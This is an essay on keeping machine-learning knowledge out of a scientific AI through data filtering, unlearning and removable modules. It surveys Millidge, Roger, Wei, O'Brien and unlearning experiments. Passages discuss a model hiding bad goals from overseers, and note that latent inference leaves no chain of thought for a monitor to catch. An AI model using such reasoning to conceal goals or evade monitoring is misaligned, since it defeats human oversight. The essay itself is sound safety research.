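# Keeping machine-learning knowledge out of a scientific AI by data filtering and unlearning

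## What it means to withhold machine-learning knowledge from a model

Large language models learn from very broad collections of text, so a model built for chemistry also learns about law, cooking and how to build language models. Some people who worry about AI systems improving AI have proposed leaving out that last subject. A developer would build a scientific AI, meaning a general model for frontier work in the physical sciences, but would keep machine-learning knowledge from it. Machine-learning knowledge here means whatever researchers have worked out about designing, training and improving AI models. Proponents hope to get new physics and chemistry from a system that is of little use for building its successor.

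Nobody seems to have published an experiment that withholds machine-learning knowledge from a scientific model. The evidence on both sides comes mostly from attempts to keep knowledge of dangerous biology or cybersecurity out of models, and from models trained only on old text. Much of the dispute is therefore about how far those results apply to machine-learning knowledge.

A laboratory might ask its model for a new superconductor, a material that carries electric current without resistance when it is cold enough. If the model's training text covered crystal structures, the behaviour of electrons in metals and how to make compounds, but included no papers on neural networks, the model can propose a compound, estimate the temperature below which its resistance vanishes and suggest a way to make it. If someone in the laboratory then asks for a better language model, it ought to be about as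 helpful as a solid-state chemist who never took an interest in computers.

AI systems from which no knowledge has been withheld already help to find superconductors. Li, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery*, built a system in which a language model directs several specialised neural networks that predict the properties of crystals. It screened 2.4 million crystals and identified 68,000 likely superconductors, and the group used its guidance to make and confirm four new ones. These superconduct only below temperatures between 2.5 and 6.5 kelvin, so they are of more scientific than practical interest. To sort its candidates, the system trained one of its neural networks further, on 158 superconductors and 385 materials that do not superconduct, and used the result as a new tool. This step matters for the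 proposal because a model without machine-learning knowledge would presumably not have come up with it, though a person could have done the training for the model or supplied the finished tool.

### Where the idea comes from

The general principle is older than today's language models. In *Minimality principle* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky assumes that whoever builds the first sufficiently advanced AI works in an extremely dangerous situation, where each bit of extra power adds a bit of extra danger. He concludes that this AI should carry out the least dangerous plan that stops later AIs from destroying the world. He judges a plan's danger mainly by the thinking it requires of the AI, and less by how many risky-looking actions it contains. He applies the same rule inside the system. If some kind of thought is dangerous but occasionally necessary, the AI should have as few such thoughts as possible.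 For example, he would make searches for strategies across every possible subject rare and visible to the programmers, and keep routine searches within one subject.

Yudkowsky does not say there which subjects to leave out. The ability to improve AI is a leading candidate because it bears directly on his premise, since it is how one system leads to a more powerful one, and because designing a superconductor does not obviously require it. The nearest early version of this idea is in Arbital, an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what their builders intend. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* describes an AI that solves protein folding and builds nanotechnology by running algorithms its builders understand, under constant human supervision and without modifying itself. The builders give up any gains from self-improvement, and nobody knows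 whether such a system could reach an important level of ability before its rivals.

A ban on self-modification restricts what a system does but not what it knows, so the system could have read every paper on neural networks as long as it did not act on them. Arbital also warns that good intentions are not enough to secure the restriction, since people cannot rewire their own brains but still invented calculators, which do arithmetic differently from brains. A commenter on the entry goes further and sees no meaningful difference between a system that modifies itself and AI systems that design AI. If that is right, a ban on self-modification is too narrow and would have to cover all AI research. Withholding machine-learning knowledge is one way to impose that broader restriction.

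Other writers have wanted to restrict an AI's knowledge directly, for other subjects or other reasons. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes a "behaviorist genie", an AI that understands matter deeply, perhaps well enough to invent nanotechnology, but models human minds little or not at all. The same entry lists "epistemic exclusion", the problem of building an AI that never learns some chosen thing. A list of design principles that began as part of a fiction project includes a broader restriction. *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag* presents the list as one for a bounded system with a single task or class of tasks. One principle, which the repost *Corrigibility at some small length by dath ilan* labels "domaining", is that the system should work out only what it needs to understand its task, and should think about separate subjects separately.

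The most direct proposal to drop machine-learning papers is meant to keep a model from evading its overseers and has little to do with slowing AI research. *The case for removing alignment and ML research*, a blog essay, proposes removing the machine-learning section of the main preprint server and the chief forums on AI alignment from the training text. The concern is a model with bad goals that hides them. To hide them well, the model would need to know how training works, how its overseers test for deception and what they are likely to look for. The proposed deletion is much the same as in the superconductor example, but a developer could succeed at either aim and fail at the other.

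### How a language model comes to know things

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. In pretraining, the long first stage, the developer runs an enormous body of text through the model in short pieces called tokens, and keeps adjusting the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to whichever token comes next. In symbols, training reduces the loss

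$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $x_t$ for the token at position $t$ and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. Subjects appear nowhere in this formula. Predicting the next word of an article on superconductivity is easier for a model that has absorbed some superconductivity, and the same goes for an article on neural networks.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, selected dataset. It also changes the weights, and developers can use it to add a subject, improve a skill or change the model's style of response. In-context learning does not change the weights. The model uses information from the prompt, or from a document fetched by a search tool, but does not retain it after the conversation ends. A chemist's model that lacks machine-learning knowledge could still use a textbook on the subject if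 given one in this way.

### Three ways to withhold a subject

Data filtering means removing text on a subject before pretraining so that the model never learns from it. Anthropic used a small classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons across an entire pretraining corpus, then pretrained pairs of models to measure the effect of removing it.

Unlearning changes the weights of a model that already has the knowledge so that the model loses it, or at least stops showing it. The developer needs a forget set, which *LLM Unlearning Without an Expert Curated Dataset* (2025) describes as data representative of the knowledge to remove, and usually a retain set of data whose knowledge the model should keep. *ConceptGuard* (2026) states the goal as an updated model that is influenced as little as possible by the forget set and maintains its performance on the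 retain set and on general tasks.

With a removable module, the developer leaves the subject in the training text but directs what the model learns about it into a reserved set of weights, which can be deleted afterwards. One training run then gives two models, one with knowledge of the subject and one without. The method works only if that knowledge stays inside the reserved weights.

Filtering excludes a subject from the training data and keeps everything else. A stricter developer could instead admit only material on an approved list, which is closer to the "domaining" principle. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, call this data curation and point out that no list can cover everything one might want from a model. This limitation hardly matters for a narrow tool, but it matters a good deal for a scientific AI because nobody can say in advance which area of chemistry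 or mathematics the next superconductor will depend on.

Developers commonly train chat models to refuse certain requests, but training one to refuse questions about neural networks would not count as withholding that knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues class this as suppression, in which the knowledge remains in the weights and a clever prompt or further training can bring it back out. Removal would mean that nobody can get the knowledge out of the model, however they ask. Filtering and unlearning both aim at removal, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite evidence that unlearning can leave traces from which the knowledge returns, and *ConceptGuard* treats unlearning as "a candidate, not a settled solution".

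### Four layers of machine-learning knowledge

Some kinds of machine-learning knowledge are much harder to withhold than others. This knowledge can be divided into four layers, from the most widely shared to the most closely held.

At the bottom is shared mathematics: gradients, linear algebra, probability. A neural network learns by gradient descent, which means finding the direction in which the loss falls fastest and taking a small step that way, over and over:

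$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta),$$

with $\eta$ for the size of the step. A materials scientist who wants to know how the atoms of a proposed crystal will settle can write $x \leftarrow x - \eta \nabla E(x)$, with atomic positions $x$ in place of the weights and energy $E$ in place of the loss. It is the same procedure. Probability overlaps in a similar way. The formula that turns a language model's raw scores into probabilities has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, by which physicists describe how a warm system spreads itself over its possible energies. No developer could delete this layer and still have a model that designs superconductors.

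The next layer is named concepts. The transformer is the network design behind most large language models, in which the model weighs each piece of text against the others around it. Reinforcement learning rewards a system for attempts that score well under the developer's rule, which makes it more likely to repeat them. A filter can search for names like these, so this layer is the easiest to target. But physical scientists use the names too. The paper by Li and colleagues is about superconductors and is full of terms such as pretraining, fine-tuning and network architecture, so someone has to decide whether a scientific AI may read it.

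Engineering practice is the layer above the concepts. It includes how to keep a long training run stable, how to choose hyperparameters (settings the developer fixes in advance, such as the step size) and how to spread the work over many thousands of chips. Much of this is in code, documentation and forum threads. In the open pretraining corpus *Dolma*, which has roughly three trillion tokens, about 2 percent of the tokens come from scientific papers, about 13 percent from code and most of the rest from general web pages. *The case for removing alignment and ML research* guesses that dropping the two main sources it names would remove about 80 percent of the material its author worries about. That may be right for ideas about testing and deception, but the figure looks too high for engineering practice, because so much of it is outside papers and alignment forums.

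The top layer consists of recent unpublished results. According to *Dolma*, the few organisations behind the most powerful models "withhold most model development details". A model trained on public text therefore starts without most of this layer, whatever its developer does about the other layers. The exception is a model that an AI company trains on its own internal documents or uses to work on its own code.

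Engineering practice and unpublished results are probably the most important knowledge to withhold if the aim is to stop AI from speeding up AI research, because a leading laboratory has them and a student with a good textbook doesn't. A proposal that removes papers mainly withholds named concepts.

### Facts, skills and general competence

The layers sort knowledge by subject matter. Knowledge can also be sorted by the form it takes in the model, into facts, skills and general competence. One fact is that a transformer compares pieces of text with one another. Documents state it, and a quiz question can check whether the model has learned it. Working out why a training run's loss has started to climb is a skill. A model might build it up from thousands of bug reports and pieces of code, none of which contains the skill itself, and a fair test has to set the model a task. General competence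 includes careful reasoning, programming, designing an experiment that isolates one cause, and noticing when a result is too good to be true. A scientific AI needs all of these abilities by definition.

The difference matters because filtering, as Siddiqui and colleagues explain, depends on finding nearly all the training data that give rise to a capability, and tracing capabilities back to data is still an open research problem. It is clear what to look for when removing facts, but often unclear when removing skills, and removing general competence is not an option. A model could therefore fail every quiz on transformers and still have a good part of a machine-learning researcher's ability, since much of that work consists of trying things and measuring what happens. Nobody has measured how large that part is.

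### The four questions

The proposal needs favourable, or nearly favourable, answers to each of four questions. Siddiqui and colleagues argue that such controls are worth having even when imperfect, because they make a capability harder to obtain, and a defender of the proposal can make the same argument.

- Is the knowledge needed? The superconductor search by Li and colleagues trained a neural network halfway through. If most frontier science now has a step like that in it, a model without machine-learning knowledge will be a worse scientist, unless people or ready-made tools can fill the gap.
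- Can it be removed? This turns partly on the methods and partly on entanglement, the degree to which knowledge of one subject comes along with knowledge of another. The shared mathematics is entangled with physics completely, and unpublished results hardly at all. Most of the argument is about what lies between.
- Can it be re-derived? A model that keeps the mathematics, the programming and the habits of experiment might work out the missing subject for itself. Siddiqui and colleagues count this among the open problems for every method of removal: a large model may rebuild what its developer took out by combining the harmless pieces that remain.
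- Can it be looked up? Everything above concerns the weights. A working scientist reads new papers, and a scientific AI with a search tool could read the withheld ones in an afternoon, in which case the developer has to control what the model can reach as well as what it learned.

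## The case for withholding it

AI safety researchers Beren Millidge and Fabien Roger have each argued at length for keeping knowledge of this kind out of a model. They worry about a model that works against its developers, and they ask what it would have to know to succeed. Neither was writing about scientific AI or about slowing AI research, but much of what they say applies here, because a model that understands how its developers trained it also understands a good part of how to train a successor.

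### Millidge's proposal

A model can act only on what it knows, so Millidge argues in *The case for removing alignment and ML research from the training dataset* that a model which has never read how developers build and test language models will find it much harder to get around them. He would remove documents on how these models work internally and on how researchers align and check them. A developer could filter more finely than by dropping whole forums and preprint sections, but Millidge would rather remove too much, since the filter will miss plenty of relevant documents anyway. One company could do this alone, though ideally everyone able to build very powerful systems would agree to it.

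He grants that a model might infer nearly all of this from knowledge of most of the internet, but he thinks it almost certainly couldn't derive it from scratch. A scientific AI would still have read most of the internet, so it seems closer to the first case than to the second, which his argument relies on.

Millidge's other main premise is that developers could perhaps make today's models, which learn from nearly everything, much safer with almost no loss of general ability. Developers have to trade some safety for ability, because an AI that knows nothing is very safe but useless.

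Millidge then answers four objections. The most important for a scientific AI is that machine-learning papers may make a model better at everything, as training on code seems to improve reasoning in general. He would be surprised by a large effect, but he is speaking only of the alignment forums, which hold little text, and expressly excludes machine-learning preprints, the material this proposal most needs to remove. He would accept some loss, and if it proved unbearable, he suggests training on plausible but subtly wrong alignment text written by existing language models. Doing the same with machine-learning text would be a poor fallback for a system meant to do physics, because false statements about gradients or probability would also be false in physics.

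Some alignment plans rely on AI systems to do alignment research, and a model that has never read any would make a poor assistant. Millidge proposes pretraining a model without this research, examining it, and fine-tuning it on the research only once its developers are convinced that it is safe. A company could likewise withhold machine learning from a scientific AI and add it later for the few people who need it. But this approach assumes that adding the subject back is fairly easy, and withholding it gives less protection if users can add it back too.

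He gives little weight to the complaint that good training text is running out. He points out that developers already discard high-quality text for legal reasons, and that the material at issue is a tiny fraction of the whole. *Dolma* supports his point about volume, since machine learning can account for only part of the 2 percent or so of text that comes from scientific papers.

The remaining objection is that a filter will miss things and a superintelligent AI might infer the rest. Millidge replies that nobody knows this yet, that the filter would very probably have some effect, and that its low cost makes even a partial effect worth having. He estimates that two sources hold about 80 percent of the material, but he shows no calculation. Removing 80 percent of the text may also remove less than 80 percent of the knowledge, since a model can learn a fact from whichever copies remain. One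 commenter thought dropping entire sites was too crude and suggested having a language model search for a narrow set of topics. Millidge agreed that his version was the broadest and crudest that would work.

### Roger's argument

Roger's 2024 essay, *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, argues for removing information from the weights, partly because a developer can test whether the removal worked. After trying to remove a thousand unrelated facts, the developer can fine-tune the model on five hundred of them and ask it about the other five hundred. The fine-tuning should make the model answer as well as it can, even if it was holding back before, so any facts still in the weights will raise its score. If the score stays low, the information is gone. Good behaviour is much harder to test, because a model can behave well only while it is being tested. Using this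 standard, Roger and Aghyad Deeb found no existing unlearning method that removed a significant fraction of the information.

The test works only if the facts are independent, and facts about machine learning often aren't. A model that relearns how gradient descent works can guess a good deal about the methods built on it, so a rising score might come from either leftover knowledge or inference. The test would suit engineering details better, such as which settings kept a particular training run stable.

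A commenter on the essay worried that the test might be too strict, because even perfectly removing everything about Harry Potter from a model might leave a gap that a little fine-tuning could fill. Roger was not convinced, because an attacker, or the model itself, could exploit that gap too. A scientific AI without machine-learning knowledge would still know the closely related mathematics and programming.

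Roger sorts knowledge by how hard it would be for a model to recover. He thinks biology, especially virology, would be very hard to rediscover from scratch, as would most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory. He thinks a model could probably rediscover known types of software vulnerability and known persuasion techniques "given enough thinking time", but he would still remove that knowledge, except from models that need it for defensive work. He expects the removal to help as long as the developer does at least basic monitoring of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers.

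Roger is also fairly hopeful about removing skills. A model needs to know Python's syntax to write Python, and it needs to know certain patterns to write a recursive function, one that calls itself. He thinks developers could remove such patterns much as they remove facts, at least from the models of the time, which he says could not have reinvented recursion. A scientific AI has to keep Python and recursion, so the developer could target only the patterns specific to machine learning.

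According to Roger, removing knowledge from a model does not take away two abilities. The model can still apply permitted knowledge to a forbidden purpose. For example, a scientific AI could take the procedure it uses to settle atoms in a crystal and apply it to the weights of a neural network. The model can also rediscover the missing knowledge or learn it from a document in its prompt, and Roger expects this second problem to grow as models become more capable. He therefore recommends removal for the period when AI systems first become very dangerous and very useful, especially if that happens without a radical change in how developers build them. He does not expect removal to reduce the risk from radically superintelligent systems.

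### Where machine learning falls

Machine learning is on neither of Roger's lists. Like virology, it is an experimental subject. People had to train transformers to find out how well they work, because nobody had deduced it from first principles. But machine-learning experiments need only computers, which a scientific AI will have, rather than the living cells and laboratory that a virologist needs. Named concepts such as the transformer therefore seem to belong with the knowledge that a model could rediscover given enough thinking time and some computing power for small trials.

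Engineering practice at the largest scale is closer to virology, in that it has to be learned by experiment. Nobody can learn what goes wrong in a training run across ten thousand chips unless somebody runs one, and many unpublished results also depend on experiments. This helps the proposal, since these kinds of knowledge matter most, but only if developers remove the code and documentation as well as the papers.

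### The argument from slowness

Roger's phrase about thinking time suggests that withholding machine-learning knowledge could help even if a model can re-derive it. A model that already knows machine learning can answer a question about it in seconds, while one that has to rebuild the subject must reason at length, train small networks to check its guesses, and use computing power that somebody pays for. All of this takes time and leaves records. The model would also have to repeat much of the work, because it loses what it worked out in one conversation unless someone saves the notes or trains it on them.

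Withholding the knowledge also delays people who would misuse it. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, which proposes a similar filter for other subjects, points out that a malicious actor would have to train an advanced model or obtain the weights of an existing one and fine-tune them. Either route takes expertise, money and time.

The weakness of this approach is that a monitor would have trouble telling the early stages of rebuilding machine learning from ordinary scientific work that uses neural networks. Li and colleagues, for example, trained one as a routine step in their search for superconductors. A sudden interest in neural networks would stand out more in a laboratory where the AI never trains them.

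Delay also helps only if people use the extra time. In *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* (2026), Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, describe an open letter from more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies. The employees asked for government support in developing tools to "pace" automated AI development, meaning to slow it deliberately. Fist and Khan want the United States to prepare in case this becomes necessary. They also warn that slowing AI could deprive society of major benefits, including new cures for diseases.

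The strongest argument for withholding machine-learning knowledge is that if a scientific AI could do chemistry but not AI research, governments could slow AI research and keep more of AI's benefits. But a company able to build a scientific AI can also train an unrestricted model for its own engineers. Withholding therefore slows AI research only where the restricted model replaces one that knows machine learning.

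### Recent proposals and practice

Anthropic already limits what some of its models will do for AI research, but the limits act on requests and leave the knowledge in the weights. The software developer Willison (2026) quotes the system card, or safety report, for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which describes measures that make Claude less effective on requests aimed at frontier AI development because recent models can accelerate their own development. Willison also quotes Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher who opposes slowing self-improvement. Howard argues that such limits create an imbalance of power, and that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should make sure its own staff can't use it either.

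Kyle O'Brien, who is building the safety laboratory Geodesic Research, has run into these limits. They flagged ambitious infrastructure work, especially analysis of records showing how chip time is used, but did not stop Fable from starting and monitoring his training runs. This suggests that Anthropic is more worried about engineering practice than about the contents of papers.

O'Brien and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to Millidge's, removing almost all discussion of AI from the pretraining text of a model with seven billion weights. This made the model somewhat less prone to misbehave in a simple test, but adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI helped far more, so they did not make filtering a central recommendation. In other work, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out only text relevant to subverting oversight, and report that the model retained general machine-learning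 knowledge.

### The argument in premises

Put together for a scientific AI, the case needs six premises.

1. AI systems speed up AI research, so there is something to slow down. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, in a study that Anthropic commissioned. Anthropic's benchmark scores rose in one year by as much as they would previously have risen in two, and METR put 80 percent of the acceleration down to AI help with code. On a simple reading, progress ran at twice the old pace and would have run at about 1.2 times that pace without the help. METR attached substantial uncertainty to the estimate, and Anthropic redacted the most useful evidence.

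2. A model without machine-learning knowledge would contribute much less to that research. There seems to be no direct measurement of this. METR's estimate is awkward for the premise, because it credits help with code, and a scientific AI has to write good code.

3. Developers can get the knowledge out. Filtering has worked fairly well for other subjects: Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, cut a model's accuracy on questions about weapons by 33 percent relative to chance. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that filtering can tolerate errors in the labels, given enough computing power in pretraining.

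4. The loss to science is small. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes filters that brought a model's score on dangerous biology close to chance with no notable loss of unrelated knowledge. Anthropic likewise found that deleting a removable module did not degrade general performance. Physics depends on the mathematics of machine learning far more than general knowledge depends on virology, so these results are weak support here. Finding out would be costly, as *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes of pretraining experiments in general, which it calls expensive, error-prone and slow to give feedback.

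5. The model could rebuild the subject only slowly, and in view of its developers. Vintage models offer the nearest test, since they have to reinvent whatever people discovered after their text ends.

6. Nobody hands the knowledge back. Filtering cannot secure this on its own: O’Brien and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, found that their filtered models could still use the missing biology when it was in the prompt. A developer would have to control the scientific AI's search tools and reading as well, and stop users from fine-tuning it.

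## The case that the knowledge cannot be kept out

The oldest objection to withholding a subject from an AI is that knowledge does not come in separable pieces. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Epistemic exclusion*, imagines an AI that does not model some chosen part of the world or of mathematics, or models it only in a deliberately crude way. If the AI can revise itself, it must also not want to model that part, or the restriction won't last. He knew of no one who had studied how to build such an AI, and he expected difficulty because most facts are linked to many others. His two examples fail for different reasons, which matters for machine learning.

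### The basement

Suppose we want an AI to be very good at predicting everything except the contents of your basement. The basement affects things outside it, such as your electricity bill and what you bring home from the hardware shop. The AI will predict those things more accurately if it has something that stands in for the basement. Yudkowsky suspects that many simple ways of excluding the basement would lead the AI to build such a stand-in, which would do the same job as a model of the basement without technically being one.

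Pretraining creates this kind of pressure because it rewards better prediction of any text, and traces of machine learning appear well outside machine-learning papers. A superconductor paper reports a neural network's error on crystals outside its training data. A chip's specification lists how fast it multiplies matrices, and a programmer asks on a forum why the loss has suddenly become infinite. A filter aimed at machine-learning papers would leave much of this text in place, and a rough understanding of how people train neural networks helps a model predict it.

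Training doesn't reward a model for predicting documents the developer has removed, so the model learns the missing knowledge only to the extent that it helps predict the remaining text. Very little of what a scientific AI reads will depend on how a laboratory kept a training run stable across ten thousand chips. The argument that the knowledge cannot be kept out therefore seems strong for named concepts and weak for large-scale engineering practice and unpublished results.

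*Connecting the Dots* (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact by combining statements from its training data. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model, on about 25,000 statements giving the distance or direction between known cities and five places identified only by code names, such as City 50337. Every known city was at least 2,000 kilometres from the hidden place, so that no single statement gave it away. The researchers then asked which country City 50337 was in, or what people ate there. The models consistently beat the baseline and could say that the city was Paris, without writing out any reasoning. This is a problem for Roger's hope that basic monitoring of a model's chain of thought would catch it recovering what its developer removed, because a model that combines the facts during training leaves no chain of thought to monitor.

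*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) relies on the same effect. The researchers fine-tuned models to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold", that never appeared in the training data, and the models learned the word anyway because the task depended on it.

These results fall short of showing that a model could infer machine learning. *Connecting the Dots* calls the ability unreliable, particularly for smaller models and complex structures, although GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5. The models were also trained on about 5,000 statements about each hidden city and had already learned about Paris, so they only had to match a new label to a familiar place. A model that has never been trained on text about transformers has no familiar concept to match the hints to. In a second task, which comes a little closer, models that saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function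 could often write down the rule, such as dividing by three and rounding down. But those rules combine operations that any language model has already learned, and the models failed on some of them.

### The mathematician and the number 333

Yudkowsky's other example is a very good mathematician who never knows or cares whether 333 is a prime number. He asks whether this mathematician would have to ignore "casting out nines", a check that works by adding up a number's digits. Dividing 10 or 100 by 9 leaves a remainder of 1, so

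$$333 = 3\cdot 100 + 3\cdot 10 + 3 \equiv 3 + 3 + 3 = 9 \equiv 0 \pmod 9.$$

So 333 is divisible by 9 and cannot be prime. He also asks what would happen if someone told the mathematician to multiply 3 by (100 + 10 + 1). The answer is 333, which shows that 3 is a factor. Deleting every statement that 333 is not prime would achieve nothing, because the fact follows from rules that the mathematician needs for every other number.

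A scientific AI can derive some of machine learning from mathematics, without inferring it from evidence. Backpropagation, the standard way to calculate the gradients used in training, repeatedly applies the chain rule of calculus, which the AI needs to know for science. But calculus doesn't answer experimental questions, such as which network designs work well.

Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, give the 333 problem an exact form. Let $K$ be the facts a model knows, $R$ a set of rules for reasoning, and $\Omega(K, R)$ everything that follows from them. A method that removes the facts $U$ has "deeply" unlearned a fact $k$ only if

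$$k \notin \Omega(K \setminus U, R).$$

To test this, they invented 100 people with 400 family relationships and wrote 48 rules connecting them. For example, if Camila's husband is Xavier and Wyatt's father is Xavier, the rules make Wyatt Camila's child. They tried four unlearning methods on four models, none with more than about eight billion weights. The methods could remove a single target fact cleanly, but they either left it deducible from the remaining facts or also destroyed more than 20 percent of the irrelevant facts. The methods worked better on the larger models.

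To stop a model from inferring a fact, a developer only has to break one link in each chain of reasoning that leads to it. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026) look for the easiest set of links to break in *Making LLMs Truly Forget*. They chose 100 facts about Harry Potter characters and searched two recent models for the chains that lead to each fact. The table gives their results for Gemma4-31B, using an unlearning method that simply trains the model to be worse at predicting the unwanted facts.

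| What they removed | Routes to the facts broken (0 to 1) | Nearby facts unchanged | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.814 |
| The target facts | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.740 |
| The targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| The targets and the cheapest set of links | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.698 |

Removing all the support wrecked the model, while the selective cut spared it but left many routes open. This result is close to the worst case, since on the other model, Qwen3.5-27B, the same method removed all the support and left 71 percent of nearby facts and nearly all of the reasoning score intact. A more worrying result for the proposal is that the selective cut worked less well as the number of target facts grew. Using it on Qwen, Wang and colleagues found that the average score for broken routes fell from 0.99 with 50 target facts to 0.73 with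 200, perhaps partly because their search missed more of the routes. Machine learning contains far more than 200 facts, and nobody has a list of the rules that connect them.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a strict standard for unlearning scientific results. Its "forget-closure" covers every statement and paraphrase of a result, the intermediate steps that imply it, and any chain of reasoning that could reconstruct it. A developer who applied this standard broadly to the transformer would soon have to remove matrix multiplication and the softmax formula, which also gives the Boltzmann distribution in physics.

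Yudkowsky grants that a good enough exclusion would serve most practical purposes, even if the AI did not predict everything else perfectly and was not completely ignorant of the excluded part. A scientific AI could know that neural networks exist, and even derive backpropagation, while being little help to a laboratory that has known both for decades. The force of the objection therefore depends on how much knowledge gets through, which is a question for people who have tried filtering.

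### Wei's report from Anthropic

By early 2026 Jerry Wei, who works on safeguards at Anthropic, had publicly explained why the company decided that data filtering was the wrong tool against chemical and biological weapons. He acknowledged that a model without the knowledge can't give it to someone who gets past its refusals or steals its weights. But removing only text directly about such weapons had relatively small effects on the models' abilities, and broader filtering gave mixed results. He thought more research might have improved those results, but probably only by removing a very broad range of biology and chemistry, which would have made the models much less useful for science. He also expected filtering to become less effective as models use tools to do their own research. Anthropic prefers classifiers that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

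Wei gave no numbers, and as one critic noticed, his statement mixes results with forecasts. Anthropic observed the small effect of narrow filtering, while the serious harm to science and the growing importance of tools are what Wei expects. His experience may still apply to machine learning. Much of what a weapons maker needs is ordinary biology and chemistry, and much of an AI researcher's work is ordinary programming and experiment, so removing only the machine-learning papers could have just as little effect.

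He said the balance could look different for other threats, and he would not rule out filtering papers on AI control (methods for getting safe work from a model that may be acting against its developers) or subjects with little or no dual use (use for both good and harmful ends). This exception fits Millidge's and Roger's aims better than it fits a scientific AI, since scientists now use neural networks all the time. But knowing how to run a training job on ten thousand chips has almost no use in chemistry, so engineering practice at that scale might qualify for filtering.

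Kyle O'Brien replied that people needed more evidence before changing their minds in either direction. He asked how much harmless neighbouring knowledge Anthropic's models had lost for each reduction in dangerous ability, and whether Anthropic had used a simple blocklist or a filter with several stages. He also wanted to know whether the tests were textbook questions or longer, expert-designed tasks, whether Anthropic had run these experiments or extrapolated from simpler ones, and what it had replaced the removed documents with. In his own project, adding extra general biology made up for most of the lost harmless knowledge. A developer filtering out machine learning could try adding extra statistics and numerical analysis.

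To limit the harm to science, O'Brien would give nearly everyone the filtered model and give registered specialists, such as biologists, a second version further pretrained on the removed material. This resembles Millidge's plan to add the subject back later. The division may suit machine learning better than biology, because most chemists do not build language models, whereas the biologists who most need the restricted knowledge are doing the science that the filter harms.

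Published experiments look more favourable to filtering than Wei's account does. Chen and colleagues, also at Anthropic, reduced dangerous knowledge without losing beneficial capabilities, and *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering individual tokens becomes more effective with scale. Part of the disagreement may be about the standard for success. One participant in the discussion understood Wei's aim as a model that can't help a weapons maker even when it has tools, which is harder to achieve than a lower score on a knowledge test. Anthropic has described control over what a model knows as more robust protection than refusals, but has also called filtering "a blunt instrument" because it produces one model with one fixed set of capabilities.

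### O'Brien's second thoughts

In autumn 2026 O'Brien wrote that he was somewhat worried that his 2025 paper had presented filtering too favorably. He still thinks that filtering prevents a model from learning a subject, but he is concerned about open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. An attacker can fine-tune such a model on the missing subject or put the material in the prompt, as O'Brien and colleagues had warned in 2025.

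He has since changed his mind about how much this matters. In summer 2025 he reasoned that an attacker with the right documents could simply read them, and would gain little from having a model do so. He now calls this poor forecasting. Although he can program, AI systems that run his experiments around the clock help him enormously. That experience comes from machine-learning research, so it applies to this proposal more directly than most of the evidence from biology does. He thinks that aggressive filtering may work for a while, but that a robust solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about the subject when someone supplies information about it, and that nobody yet knows how to do this.

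He was also unimpressed by a recent commercial attempt. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed cyber-related data from the training of its open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro while keeping its general coding skills. The model scored 81.0 percent on the company's internal hacking test, against 90.5 percent for a similar version without the measures, and still beat its predecessor. No outsider has verified the figures. If they are right, a model that keeps its programming ability also keeps most of a specialised skill built on it. The same would be true of machine learning in a scientific AI, though how far the comparison holds depends on how thoroughly Moonshot filtered the data.

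### Three separate claims

People who doubt that a developer can keep machine-learning knowledge from a model often conflate three claims: that the knowledge is entangled with other subjects, that the model could re-derive it, and that the model could look it up. Any of these can be true without the others, and each calls for a different response from the developer.

The entanglement claim is that removing machine-learning knowledge would also remove knowledge a scientific AI needs. Yudkowsky makes this claim when he talks about the basement, and Wei makes it when he says that effective filtering would take out too much biology and chemistry. For the claim to defeat the proposal, the material that physical scientists need would have to contain a large share of what an AI laboratory needs. Apart from the shared mathematics, programming is the most likely area of such overlap. Even where the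 claim is true, the developer can still accept a somewhat worse scientific AI.

Re-derivation means that a model works out a subject for itself after its developer has successfully removed it. Yudkowsky's 333 is the pure case. A commenter on O'Brien's 2025 work gave a more practical example: a model that knows nothing about bombs might still answer a request for a compact device that releases a lot of energy in every direction in under a second. On this view, a developer can't remove the abilities that would reconstruct the knowledge, because the same abilities make the model useful. The commenter acknowledged that language models might never become good at such reconstruction. To re-derive machine learning, a model would need more than clever reasoning. It would have to be able to run experiments, small experiments would have to be informative about large systems, and it would have to catch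 up with a field that keeps moving.

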